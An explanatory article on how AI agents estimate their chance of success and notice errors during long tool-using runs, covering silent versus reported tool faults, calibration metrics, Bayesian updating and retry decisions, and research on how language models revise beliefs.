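# Tracking confidence and noticing errors during long AI agent runs

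## What an agent run is and what can be estimated during it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running code or querying a database, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. A task can take anywhere from a few actions to hundreds, and people rarely check each one as it happens. It therefore matters whether the agent, or another program monitoring it, can tell partway through that the work has gone wrong. This requires updating an estimate of the chance of success during the run and recognizing bad results when they arrive.

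An invented example illustrates most of the terms. A manager asks an agent to write the company's third-quarter sales, minus refunds, to a report file. The database holds 2,000 orders for the quarter, worth $4.1 million. The query tool returns at most 1,000 rows at a time, and its output doesn't show that there is a limit.

| Step | Action | What came back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | List the tables in the database | customers, orders, refunds |
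| 2 | List the columns of the orders table | order number, date, region, amount |
| 3 | Fetch all third-quarter orders | Error: the query timed out |
| 4 | Fetch the same orders, amounts only | 1,000 amounts, no error |
| 5 | Add up the amounts | $2.0 million |
| 6 | Fetch the quarter's total refunds | $0.1 million |
| 7 | Write the net figure to the report | File saved |
| 8 | Read the report back | "Net sales, Q3: $1.9 million" |

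The agent then ends with a message that the report is ready. The correct figure was $4.0 million.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle behind a run like this for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model a prompt containing its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with particular inputs. The program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. The result of an action is called an observation, an action and its observation make up a step, and the whole sequence of steps is a run, or trajectory.

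The model only turns text into more text. The prompts and code around it, called the scaffold or harness, make it an agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes the control loop, the environment where tools run, the memory and the retry logic in the scaffold. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in two scaffolds, and a test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together.

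Everything the model takes into account at a step must fit in its context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) it can handle in one call. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with the entire previous prompt. In a scaffold like that, the prompt at step 8 still contains the 1,000 amounts from step 4 and every figure the model derived from them.

Whether a run succeeded depends on the state of the world when it ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The sales run produced a wrong report despite its clean transcript.

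### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

An agent's confidence can be about the task, the current step or a particular belief. The success estimate is the probability that the task will succeed, given everything in the run so far. Step confidence is the probability that the current action is correct. Confidence in a belief concerns a single claim that later steps rely on, such as "these are all the orders".

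In the sales run, they diverge early. Step 3 fails outright, but the chance of finishing the task hardly changes because the agent can try again. Step 5 is correct because the addition is exact, but the belief that the orders are complete is false, and the run is heading for a wrong answer. Step 4 is harder to label because the query was well formed and asked for the right thing but didn't return what the task needed. Anyone who scores steps has to choose whether success means making the right query or getting the needed result, and that choice changes what "step confidence" means.

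An agent can hold a false belief and still complete the task correctly. If the manager had only asked whether any order exceeded $50,000, and one of the first 1,000 did, those rows would have been enough. The agent could also have fetched every row and still failed by using the wrong dates, because the company's third quarter starts in October.

Multiplying the step confidences together can give the wrong success estimate for a run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a coin. Suppose a task has two steps that each succeed half the time, so the right confidence for each is 50%. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, the task succeeds half the time. If step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the task never succeeds. The product is 25% in both cases. This kind of dependence is common in real runs. For example,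 steps 5 and 7 of the sales run both inherit the missing rows from step 4. Multiplication also assumes that no later step can repair a failed one, but step 4 was a retry of step 3.

Other ways to condense a run into one number include taking the average of the step values or only the last value, both listed in *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Such a number can be useful for ranking runs even if it isn't a probability.

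The success estimate also depends on the information used to make it. After step 4, an engineer who knows about the row limit would expect a wrong report unless something prompts a check. The agent has only the text in its context, where the only clue is a suspiciously round row count. That clue should lower its estimate somewhat, and Bayes' rule determines by how much.

### Loud and quiet faults

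The tool failed twice, at step 3 with an error message and at step 4 without one. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) calls the first kind of fault loud and the second quiet. A loud fault gives the agent an error message, such as that the service timed out, the tool no longer exists, or a parameter has a new name. A quiet fault gives it a result that looks normal but is wrong or incomplete, such as a shifted number or a list with an item missing.

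The same difference appears in technical standards for tools. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Under its specification, *Tools* (2026), a result can include a field called isError. When a tool fails on a bad input, the field is true and the text explains the problem, for instance that a departure date must be in the future. For an ordinary result the field is false, which means only that the tool reported no failure. A server with a row limit, working as designed, could return half a table marked isError: false.

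Some errors don't reach the model. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces what the specification classes as a protocol error, which the client program may pass on to the model or withhold. The documentation for the protocol's TypeScript software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". Whoever builds the scaffold therefore decides whether the model sees such an error.

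Tool builders deliberately cap outputs because long results use up the context window, so half-tables are not unusual. According to Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, the company's coding agent Claude Code limited tool responses to 25,000 tokens by default as of September 2025. The guide recommends that a truncated response include instructions for the agent, such as advice to run several narrow searches. In the sales run, a line reading "showing 1,000 of 2,000 rows" would have been enough for the agent to learn of the problem without having to infer it.

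### From noticing to recovery

A bad tool result need not ruin the task. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the part of the system's state that has gone wrong, and a failure as a departure from correct service that the user can observe. Here the unannounced row limit is the fault, the incomplete set of amounts in the agent's context is the error, and the wrong figure in the report is the failure. The paper stresses that many errors never become failures. The agent took two more steps before it wrote the report, and a single query counting the orders during those steps would have shown that some were missing.

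What happens in that interval has stages. Jambon (1997), in *Error Recovery Representations in Interactive System Development*, gives the usual division for human error as detection, explanation and recovery. For agents it helps to split the last part, since doing something different is not the same as ending up in the right place:

- Noticing is treating a result as a problem.
- Diagnosing is working out what caused it.
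- Changing course is taking a different action in response.
- Recovering is reaching the correct end state or answer despite the fault.

When the request timed out at step 3, the agent noticed the error message, attributed the timeout to the size of the request, and asked for less data. It didn't notice, diagnose or correct the problem of the missing rows. If it had noticed the round number, it might have diagnosed a row limit and recovered by asking the database to compute the total.

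An agent can complete some of these stages without the others. It might notice that the row count looks odd, add a caveat to the report and submit the wrong total anyway. It might notice the odd count but wrongly attribute it to a slow quarter. It could also recover without noticing anything, if it asked the database for the sum at step 5 because that was quicker. These cases call for different fixes, but they can't be distinguished by a score that records only the final result.

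Kraishan defines measurable criteria for some of the stages. An agent has changed course if its first action after the fault uses a different tool or different inputs. It has recovered if the environment ends in the same state as when the same model does the task without the fault. Three or more calls in a row to the same tool count separately as repetition. These criteria are easy to apply, but the first is lenient because a trivial edit to the same query would meet it.

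### Scoring a success estimate

An agent's stated confidence is the number it gives when asked how likely it is to succeed. This confidence is well calibrated if the numbers match how often runs succeed, so that about 70% of the runs given 70% succeed. Good discrimination is a separate property, which means that successful runs get higher numbers than failed ones.

Three hypothetical agents each attempt the same 100 tasks and complete the same 30. Agent A estimates a 30% chance of success on every run. Agent B estimates 60% on 40 runs, of which 24 succeed, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 succeed. Agent C sorts the runs into the same two groups as B but estimates 95% for the first group and 70% for the second.

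| Agent | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: always 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B: 60% or 10% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| C: 95% or 70% | 0.50 | 0.415 | 0.79 |

Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the procedure. An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and success rate. The evaluator then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. For agent C the gaps are 35 points on 40% of the runs and 60 points on the rest, which gives 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.50. With real data the result depends partly on how many bins the evaluator uses.

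AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher number than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Agent B's 30 successes and 70 failures make 2,100 pairs. The success has the higher number in 1,296 pairs and the two runs tie in 708, so the AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or 0.79. Random guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and an AUROC of 1.0 means every success has a higher number than every failure.

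The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and lower is better. Agent A scores 0.49 on each success and 0.09 on each failure, averaging 0.21. Lin and colleagues describe a standard way to split the score into parts. Agent B's score is 0.06 lower than A's because B separates likely successes from likely failures. Agent C gets the same 0.06 reduction for separating them, but its inflated probabilities add 0.265 to its score.

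Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out failures because it is the same for every run. A rule that stops a run when confidence falls below some threshold will stop all of A's runs or none. Agent C is very overconfident, but someone with records of its past runs can correct for this by reading 95% as 60% and 70% as 10%, which gives the same confidence values as agent B. No such correction can help with A, since it would change every run's confidence by the same amount. This is a good reason to distrust a calibration figure that comes without a discrimination figure. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses all three measures for whole runs, with one confidence value and one success label per run.

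### Why long runs are harder

Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single user message. Over that many steps, even a small chance of error at each one adds up. The agent can also lose evidence of an error. When a Codex conversation exceeds a set number of tokens, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. If something similar happened after step 5 of the sales run, and the shorter version kept "gross sales: $2.0 million" but dropped the row count, the agent would lose its only clue that anything was missing.

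Long runs also make the success estimate harder to define and check. At step 10 of 200, the estimate has to allow for mistakes and repairs the agent hasn't made yet. Lin and colleagues therefore require it to be calibrated separately at each point in the run, judged only on runs that get that far. Suppose an agent estimates a 50% chance of success at both step 5 and step 50. If 60% of the runs that reach step 5 succeed, but only 30% of those that reach step 50 do, the estimate is too low at step 5 and too high at step 50. An evaluator who pools the two steps will miss the overconfidence at step 50, when the agent has done the most work, because the errors partly cancel.

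## How confidence should change after an unexpected result

A coding agent estimates its chance of success at 0.60, then runs a test on the code it has written so far. In past runs, the test failed at this stage in 80% of the runs that eventually failed and in 30% of the runs that eventually succeeded, because the agent often fixed the problem afterward. Bayes' rule turns these figures into a new success estimate, and the calculation is simplest with odds.

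The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so an estimate of 0.60 means odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result in runs that will succeed divided by its probability in runs that will fail:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

| Test result | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New estimate |
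| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fail | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Pass | 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 | 5.25 | 0.84 |

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability. This updated probability is the starting estimate when the next result arrives.

If the test failed just as often in successful runs as in failed ones, the estimate should stay at 0.60, however alarming the error message looks. When a failure does carry information, the size of the drop also depends on the starting estimate. An agent at 0.95 would fall only to 0.88 after the same failed test.

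### The average estimate should not move

Before running the test, the agent can work out how likely the test is to fail: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50. Its estimate therefore has an equal chance of dropping to 0.36 or rising to 0.84, and the average of the two is the original 0.60. For any test and any starting estimate, the average of the possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals the starting estimate. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, call this the martingale property, meaning that the expected change in belief, given the current belief, is zero. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, explain that this is because an agent that expected its estimate to rise should have raised it already.

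The changes a rational agent expects in its confidence should average to zero, weighted by their probability. Both papers state this less precisely, as a rule that the agent can't predict the direction of its next update. An agent at 0.90 might expect a 95% chance of a routine result, which would raise its confidence to 0.92, and a 5% chance of a bad surprise, which would lower it to 0.52. The next update will probably be upward, but the average is still 0.90. Akke and colleagues point out that the size of an update can also be predictable, since an agent that has already seen most of the evidence should expect only small changes.

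The property allows confidence to fall on average in the runs that will fail. In those runs the test fails 80% of the time, so confidence falls on average from 0.60 to 0.46. In runs that will succeed, it rises on average to 0.70. The agent doesn't know which kind of run it is in, and the movements cancel when averaged over both kinds.

A steady rise or fall in average confidence across all runs is an error, however. Suppose an agent's estimates over the same 100 runs average 0.50 at step 5 and 0.70 at step 50. Those runs have a single success rate, so at least one of the averages is wrong. An evaluator comparing the averages has to keep finished runs in them at their last estimate, because otherwise the average can fall when easy tasks end early. Researchers have tested language models for this kind of drift, but Akke and colleagues warn that noise in measuring beliefs can make a rational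 agent look irrational.

### Which cause a failed call points to

How much a failed tool call should lower the agent's estimate of success depends on why the call failed, and so does the right next action. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts failures by the response they call for. After a temporary server error, the agent should repeat the call. If a tool rejects an empty argument, the agent should fill it in. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Other errors, such as a missing file, are ambiguous because the right response depends on the context.

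*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates transient faults from permanent ones, among both quiet and loud faults. A retry can clear a transient fault, but a permanent one requires another tool, or a clean stop if there is none.

Neither scheme tells the agent which kind of fault it is facing. Suppose it tries to open a sales file and gets the reply "file not found". It could be facing any of four causes, with invented probabilities:

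| Possible cause | Probability | Right response | If it repeats the call | If it lists the folder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing fault on the file server | 10% | Retry | Works half the time | The file is there |
| Wrong argument (misspelled name) | 40% | Correct the name | Fails | A similar name is there |
| False belief about the environment (reports are in another folder) | 35% | Search elsewhere | Fails | No such file |
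| Impossible task (the file doesn't exist) | 15% | Tell the user | Fails | No such file |

If the agent repeats the call and it fails, the chance of a passing fault falls from 10% to 5%. The failure was expected under each of the other three causes, so their relative odds don't change, and the agent has learned almost nothing about what to do. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give their agent the rule that an outcome every rival explanation predicts doesn't count as evidence for any of them. Listing the folder is much more useful because it separates the misspelling from the other causes. Telling a misplaced file from a nonexistent one takes a wider search.

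The agent's estimate of success is an average over the possible causes of the error, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the agent would finish 90% of the time after a passing fault or a misspelling, 70% of the time if the file is elsewhere, and never if the file doesn't exist. Its estimate after the error is then about 0.70. If the directory listing shows neither the file nor a similar name, only two causes remain: a 70% chance that the file is elsewhere and a 30% chance that it doesn't exist. The estimate drops to 0.49.

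### When to stop retrying

Retrying is the right response to a temporary fault, but each failed retry is evidence that the fault is permanent. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that a fault is temporary, in which case each retry works half the time, and a 0.3 chance that it is permanent. A retry is half as likely to fail if the fault is temporary as if it is permanent, so each failure halves the odds that the fault is temporary. Those odds start at 7 to 3 and fall to 3.5 to 3 after one failure, 1.75 to 3 after two and 0.875 to 3 after three.

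Whether the agent should retry again depends on how long a retry takes and on the alternative. Here each retry takes one minute, and the agent could instead get the data by a route that always works but takes six minutes.

| Failed retries so far | Chance the fault is passing | Chance the next retry works | Expected minutes saved by one more retry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
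| 1 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.11 | −0.3 |

The agent should retry three times and then switch. In general, it should retry as long as

p × s × V > c

where p is the chance that the fault is passing, s is the chance that a retry works if so, V is what a working call saves compared with the alternative, and c is the cost of a retry. The agent doesn't need to plan several retries ahead. Every failure lowers p, so once a retry isn't worth its cost, no later one will be either.

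Three is also a common default. The framework described in *EffGen* (2026), for agents built on small models, allows three retries for temporary errors and none for errors it classes as unrecoverable. Woo and colleagues report that a plugin for Google's agent framework also stops at three. But the right number depends on how long the alternative takes. In the example, the agent should retry only once if the slower route took three minutes, and four times if it took twelve.

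The calculation assumes that retries are independent. If the server is going to be down for ten minutes, three retries within five seconds will all fail and give the agent no more information than one would. The chance of a passing fault should then stay near 0.54 instead of falling to 0.23. The EffGen framework roughly doubles the wait after each failure to avoid overloading the service, and the longer waits also make each failure more informative.

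It also assumes that the only downside of a retry is the time it takes. When a payment request times out, the payment may have gone through, and a second request could charge the customer twice. If the chance of a double charge is 10% and sorting one out takes 100 minutes, a retry adds an average of ten minutes of work, far more than it could save in the table.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry after a timeout as justified only when the agent has proof that the first request never ran, or when the request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognize a repeat and apply it only once. It scores each decision in every hidden situation that fits what the agent saw, so a reckless retry can't pass just because the first request happened to fail. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper that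 checks the outside system's state before allowing a retry. For the payment, that means looking up whether a charge exists.

### A well-formed value that looks wrong

To catch a fault that raises no error, the agent has to judge whether the returned value is plausible. In the sales run, the query for the quarter's orders returned exactly 1,000 rows. Suppose that 2% of query results are incomplete. About 1% of complete results have a row count that is a multiple of 100 by chance, but 20% of incomplete ones do, because people tend to set row limits at round numbers. The odds that the result is incomplete start at 2 to 98. The round count is 20 times more likely if rows are missing, so the odds become 40 to 98, a probability of 29%.

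The result is still probably complete, and an agent that threw away every such result would usually be discarding good data. But if a query that counts the orders takes one minute, and a wrong total would take 20 minutes to repair later, running the query saves time on average whenever the chance of a fault is above 1/20, or 5%. The agent should therefore check at 29% but not at 2%.

The suspicion should also lower the agent's estimate of success. If its chance of success is 0.90 with complete data and zero with incomplete data, the estimate falls from 0.88 to 0.64 when it sees the row count. If a check then confirms that the data is complete, the estimate rises to 0.90.

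The factor of 20 is invented, but the agent should run the check whether the factor is 5, which would put the chance of missing rows at 9%, or 100, which would put it at 67%. Some results are much stronger evidence of an error. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a negative stock count, which a correct inventory system should almost never return.

### Where the rule is hard to apply

The likelihoods in these examples are given, but a real agent has to obtain them. Song, Li and Liu (2026) estimated them from past records in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*. They split a model's written reasoning on math problems into segments and updated the chance of a correct final answer after each one. They used the logarithm of the odds, so each segment added or subtracted evidence.

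When the only evidence was a numerical confidence score, the updates often gave better probabilities without ranking the attempts better. On problems from the AIME 2025 math competition, with a 14-billion-parameter model, the Brier score was 0.18 lower than a moving-average baseline's, but AUROC was 0.11 below the best simple baseline. Adding features of the text, such as phrases in which the model corrected itself, improved ranking in some settings. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, AUROC was then 0.11 above the best baseline. The models were solving math problems without tools, so the figures may not carry over to agents.

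Without past records, a language model can estimate the probabilities needed for the update. *Belief at Risk* (2026) uses a model's probability assessment in place of the likelihood and raises it to a power below one to reduce overconfidence. With a power of one half, the factor of 20 in the row-count example would shrink to about 4.5, and the chance of missing rows would be 8% instead of 29%. The model's assessment may already reflect how common such faults are, in which case the update counts that information twice.

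Treating correlated evidence as independent causes overconfidence even when every likelihood is right. If three tests fail, each with the likelihoods from the coding example, counting them as independent lowers the estimate from 0.60 to 0.07. But if all three call the same broken function, they amount to one failure and the estimate should be 0.36. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method, which computes each segment's evidence from all the text so far, so it overlaps heavily with the evidence from earlier segments.

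Bayes' rule also divides belief only among the causes on the agent's list. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) names an incomplete list of hidden states as one source of error in an agent's beliefs. The retry example lists only two causes, a temporary fault and a permanent one. If the real problem is a misspelled argument, after three failures the agent will be 77% sure of a permanent fault and abandon a tool that works.

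One partial safeguard is to add explanations when the existing ones keep failing. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a program tracks a limited set of candidate states of the world. A strict version of this method can rule out every candidate after several mismatches, so the program adds new candidates that fit the observations.

The hardest complication is that the agent's later actions affect the likelihoods. The 30% in the coding example includes runs in which the test failed and the agent repaired the code. Suppose a better scaffold lets the agent rescue half of the runs that would have been lost after a failed test. The estimate after a failure should then rise from 0.36 to 0.68, and the estimate before the test from 0.60 to 0.76. The likelihood ratio for a failure rises from 0.375 to 0.67, so failing the same test is now weaker evidence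 that the run will fail. An agent that relies on figures from an old scaffold can therefore misjudge its chances in a new one.

### Agents with an explicit belief state

An ordinary agent's beliefs about its environment are only implicit in the growing text of the run. Several groups have built agents that write these beliefs down and update them separately. These agents track the state of the environment, and an estimate of whether the whole task will succeed would have to be derived from it.

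*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) comes closest to textbook Bayesian updating. A program outside the language model stores a probability for every possible hidden state. After each action, the program adjusts these probabilities for how the action may have changed the world, then multiplies each by the likelihood of the observation in that state and rescales them to add up to one. The language model receives only the resulting probabilities and chooses the next action. If an observation has zero probability under every state, the program flags it, because either its model of the world is wrong or something unforeseen has happened.

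They tested it with GPT-4o on the Tiger problem, a standard exercise in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one sound, opening the door more likely to be safe loses 6.5 points on average. After two sounds from the same door, the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door gains 6.7 points on average.

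Without the engine, GPT-4o always opened a door immediately, even when it kept a written description of its beliefs, and it succeeded in 32 of 40 episodes (80%). With the engine, it usually listened first and succeeded in 38 of 40 (95%). The evidence is thin because a second batch of 25 episodes with the same settings succeeded only 84% of the time.

The engine had no clear advantage on a larger task with 64 hidden states, in which the agent probed a simulated network for weak points. The agent with written beliefs had the highest average score, though the differences were within the noise. The abstract describes six comparison methods, ten ablations (tests that remove or change one component) and a replication on an open model, but the experiments included only two of those methods, three of the ablations and no replication. The approach also requires someone to supply the likelihoods and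 a short list of possible states. Few real tool environments provide either, and the guarantees don't hold if the supplied model is wrong.

The EvoBelief agent stores rules of the form "under this condition, this action has this effect", and it doesn't need likelihoods in advance. When an outcome contradicts its prediction, it can keep several rival explanations and test them with evidence from its ordinary work or by running an experiment. It ignores failures of the interface or connection because they aren't evidence about the environment. The agent can't confirm a rule using only the unexpected result that led it to propose the rule. In most settings, a rule needs support from at least two episodes involving different objects before the agent can use it in a plan. The agent narrows or drops the rule if later results contradict it.

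In one household task, the agent had to cool a mug. A version of EvoBelief that couldn't learn rules tried to cool it from across the kitchen, got the reply "Nothing happens", and didn't recover within its 50-decision limit. The version that could learn rules had learned from earlier tasks with bread and lettuce that cooling works only at the open fridge, and it finished in ten decisions. Over 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, learning rules raised the success rate from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4. When both versions could also look up past results, the gains were smaller, at 11 and 22 percentage points.

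A more direct test of belief revision used a grid world in which the key that opened a door changed without notice halfway through. In one variant with extra hidden rules, EvoBelief with Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 78% of episodes before the change and 82% after. The version of EvoBelief that couldn't learn rules almost never succeeded.

Wang and colleagues tested the method only in text environments. It counts confirmations, but a noisy environment would need a statistical test. Its experiments also use up actions, some of which would be expensive or irreversible in a real system.

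In other systems, the language model itself writes and revises the belief state. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) has the model fill in a structured belief field with every tool call. The paper states that this is not "Bayesian inference in any technical sense", since there are no explicit likelihoods.

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to label each claim about the environment on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". Average success in text games was higher than when a model was trained to act directly, rising from 58% to 73% with Qwen2.5-3B and from 74% to 79% with Qwen3-4B. The Brier score of the labeled claims fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode, so the labels became more accurate as evidence came in.

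A written belief state can contain mistakes, such as listing a microwave as both open and closed. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore added a second component that checks every update for contradictions within the belief state and with the evidence. They compared the full system with five alternatives on four benchmarks, using Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, and it had the best overall score every time.

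The system's gains on LOCA-Bench, a set of long tasks, depended on the checking. Without it, the system scored about the same as an agent that reread the raw history, and slightly worse with two of the three models. On a benchmark of diagnosing software failures, the full system with Qwen3.7-Plus raised accuracy from 24% to 39% but used five times as many tokens, mostly to write and check beliefs.

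## Whether language models revise beliefs that observations contradict

Most agents don't keep a written belief state, so researchers have to infer what an agent believes from its text, its internal activity or its choices. In some studies that do this, models held on to their first view, and in others they changed it too much. One reason for the difference is that some studies gave the model new evidence and others only gave it more time to reason.

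### Reasoning without new evidence

The Martingale Score, which He and colleagues introduced in December 2025, tests whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. Across many questions, an evaluator records the model's belief before and after a step of reasoning and fits a line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M is the score. It should be zero for a rational agent because of the martingale property. A positive slope means entrenchment, where high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. A negative slope means that high and low beliefs tend to move back toward each other, as they would if the model had overreacted to earlier evidence. With a slope of 0.10, a belief that starts at 0.80 gains on average 0.05 more per step than one that starts at 0.30.

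He and colleagues applied the score to six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast real events, assessed opinions from an online debating forum, and predicted whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o also served as the judge, assigning a probability to the belief expressed in each step of the reasoning. Its probabilities correlated well with those of two human readers (0.88 and 0.72), though each person rated only about 20 problems.

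When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and task. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely helped, with an average slope over all tasks of 0.072, compared with 0.075 without it. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, however, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

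Entrenchment was associated with worse forecasts. With step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for always estimating 50%. At a slope of 0.04, the forecasts were worse than always estimating 50%.

A positive slope can also appear when a model's beliefs haven't changed. If the model hedges in its opening lines and is more definite at the end, a judge may read 0.80 and then 0.90 for a belief that was 0.90 throughout, and 0.20 and then 0.10 for one that was 0.10 throughout. The link with poor forecasts is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The score also can't detect a constant bias, because a model that raised every estimate by 0.10, whatever the evidence, would have a slope of zero.

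The larger limitation for agents is that He and colleagues studied only the model's own reasoning, with no outside evidence to contradict it. They left the model's response to such evidence for later work. A model's beliefs can also shift when it merely repeats itself. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. An experiment on how models respond to observations therefore needs a comparison in which the model receives no new information.

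### When experimental results come in

In a September 2026 study, Akke and colleagues applied the Martingale Score to a task with a steady supply of new data. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 chose batches of experiments over ten rounds, for example to find the best ingredients for a chemical reaction. The experimental results came from existing datasets. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, read the models' reasoning and estimated the probability that each option, such as a solvent, belonged to the best combination. The belief tests covered 1,350 campaigns on six datasets.

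Their second test compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a rational agent, total movement on average equals the total fall in uncertainty.

The coding agent from the previous section shows why. Its estimate moves from 0.60 to either 0.36 or 0.84, with equal chance. In both cases, the squared changes in the probabilities of success and failure add up to a movement of 2 × 0.24², or 0.115. Uncertainty starts at 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48 and ends at 0.461 or 0.269, an average fall of 0.115. If the estimate instead drops to 0.36 and then returns to 0.60, it has moved twice without reducing uncertainty. A rational agent will sometimes do this, but if movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty when averaged over many runs, that suggests the agent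 is over-reacting.

Both tests give wrong results when the belief readings are noisy. If an agent's belief stays at 0.60 but the judge reads it as 0.65 and then 0.60, the belief appears to fall after a high reading. Such errors give even a rational agent a negative slope. If the reading errors have variance σ² and the true beliefs have variance V, a rational agent's slope is about −σ²/(V + σ²). The errors also add 2σ² of false movement at every step.

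To correct the slope, Akke and colleagues related each change in belief to the reading one step earlier, which doesn't share an error with either reading in the change. To correct the movement, they estimated the noise from how strongly consecutive moves reversed each other, and subtracted it. They checked both corrections on a simulated rational agent with added noise:

| Measure | Correct value | Without correction | With correction |
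| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Martingale Score | 0 | −0.035 | +0.002 |
| Excess movement | 0 | +0.024 | −0.001 |

This kind of noise can't explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, since it pushes the slope down and their slopes were positive.

With the corrections in place, the language models still over-reacted. Excess movement was positive and the slope negative at every step, with a similar pattern in all five models. The first update was about three times as large as the later ones. The results were much the same whether the prompt named the real chemicals, gave them generic labels, or disguised the problem as a choice among things like cars and trees.

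The movement correction is cautious because it also removes some real over-reaction, which tends to make an agent reverse itself. But both corrections assume that the judge's errors are unrelated from one step to the next, which isn't true if the judge repeatedly misreads the same phrase. The beliefs were also overconfident compared with the true data, and Akke and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the overconfidence came from the judge and how much from the models. The belief tests covered models that reasoned over a table of past results, without tools.

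### Updates that shrink over a long interaction

Neither of those tests requires knowing how strong the evidence was, so they can't show whether a particular update was the right size. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses games in which the right size is known. In one, a model repeatedly plays against an opponent of one of two types. The prompt describes how each type tends to play, for example that the first plays action A 28% of the time and the second 63%. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the second type should rise by a factor of 2.25, whether in round 2 or round 15.

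They measured the model's beliefs by asking it directly and by training a linear probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the opponent's type from the language model's internal activity. They compared each change in the logarithm of the odds with the change that Bayes' rule requires. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a lower slope means they are too small.

For the internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, the slope was about 1 in early rounds and later fell below 1. The correlation between actual and correct updates dropped to less than half its initial value by round 10. Updates also shrank with Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and in a poker game and a word game about a hidden identity. The prompts were short, so an overfull context window wasn't the cause.

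The correlation also declined for the beliefs that the models stated when asked, which involve no probe, so the pattern is probably not just the result of a probe becoming less sensitive late in the game. In another experiment, probes at round 15 could most easily recover the opponent's first and latest actions from Llama's internal activity, and had the most difficulty with those from the middle rounds. If agents behave similarly, a contradiction that arrives midway through a run may affect an agent's later beliefs less than one at the start.

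This conflicts less directly than it seems with the over-reaction in the chemistry study, which used newer models and noisy evidence of unknown strength, and tested only for beliefs that moved more than they settled. The two studies don't support a blanket correction, such as always telling an agent to trust new results more.

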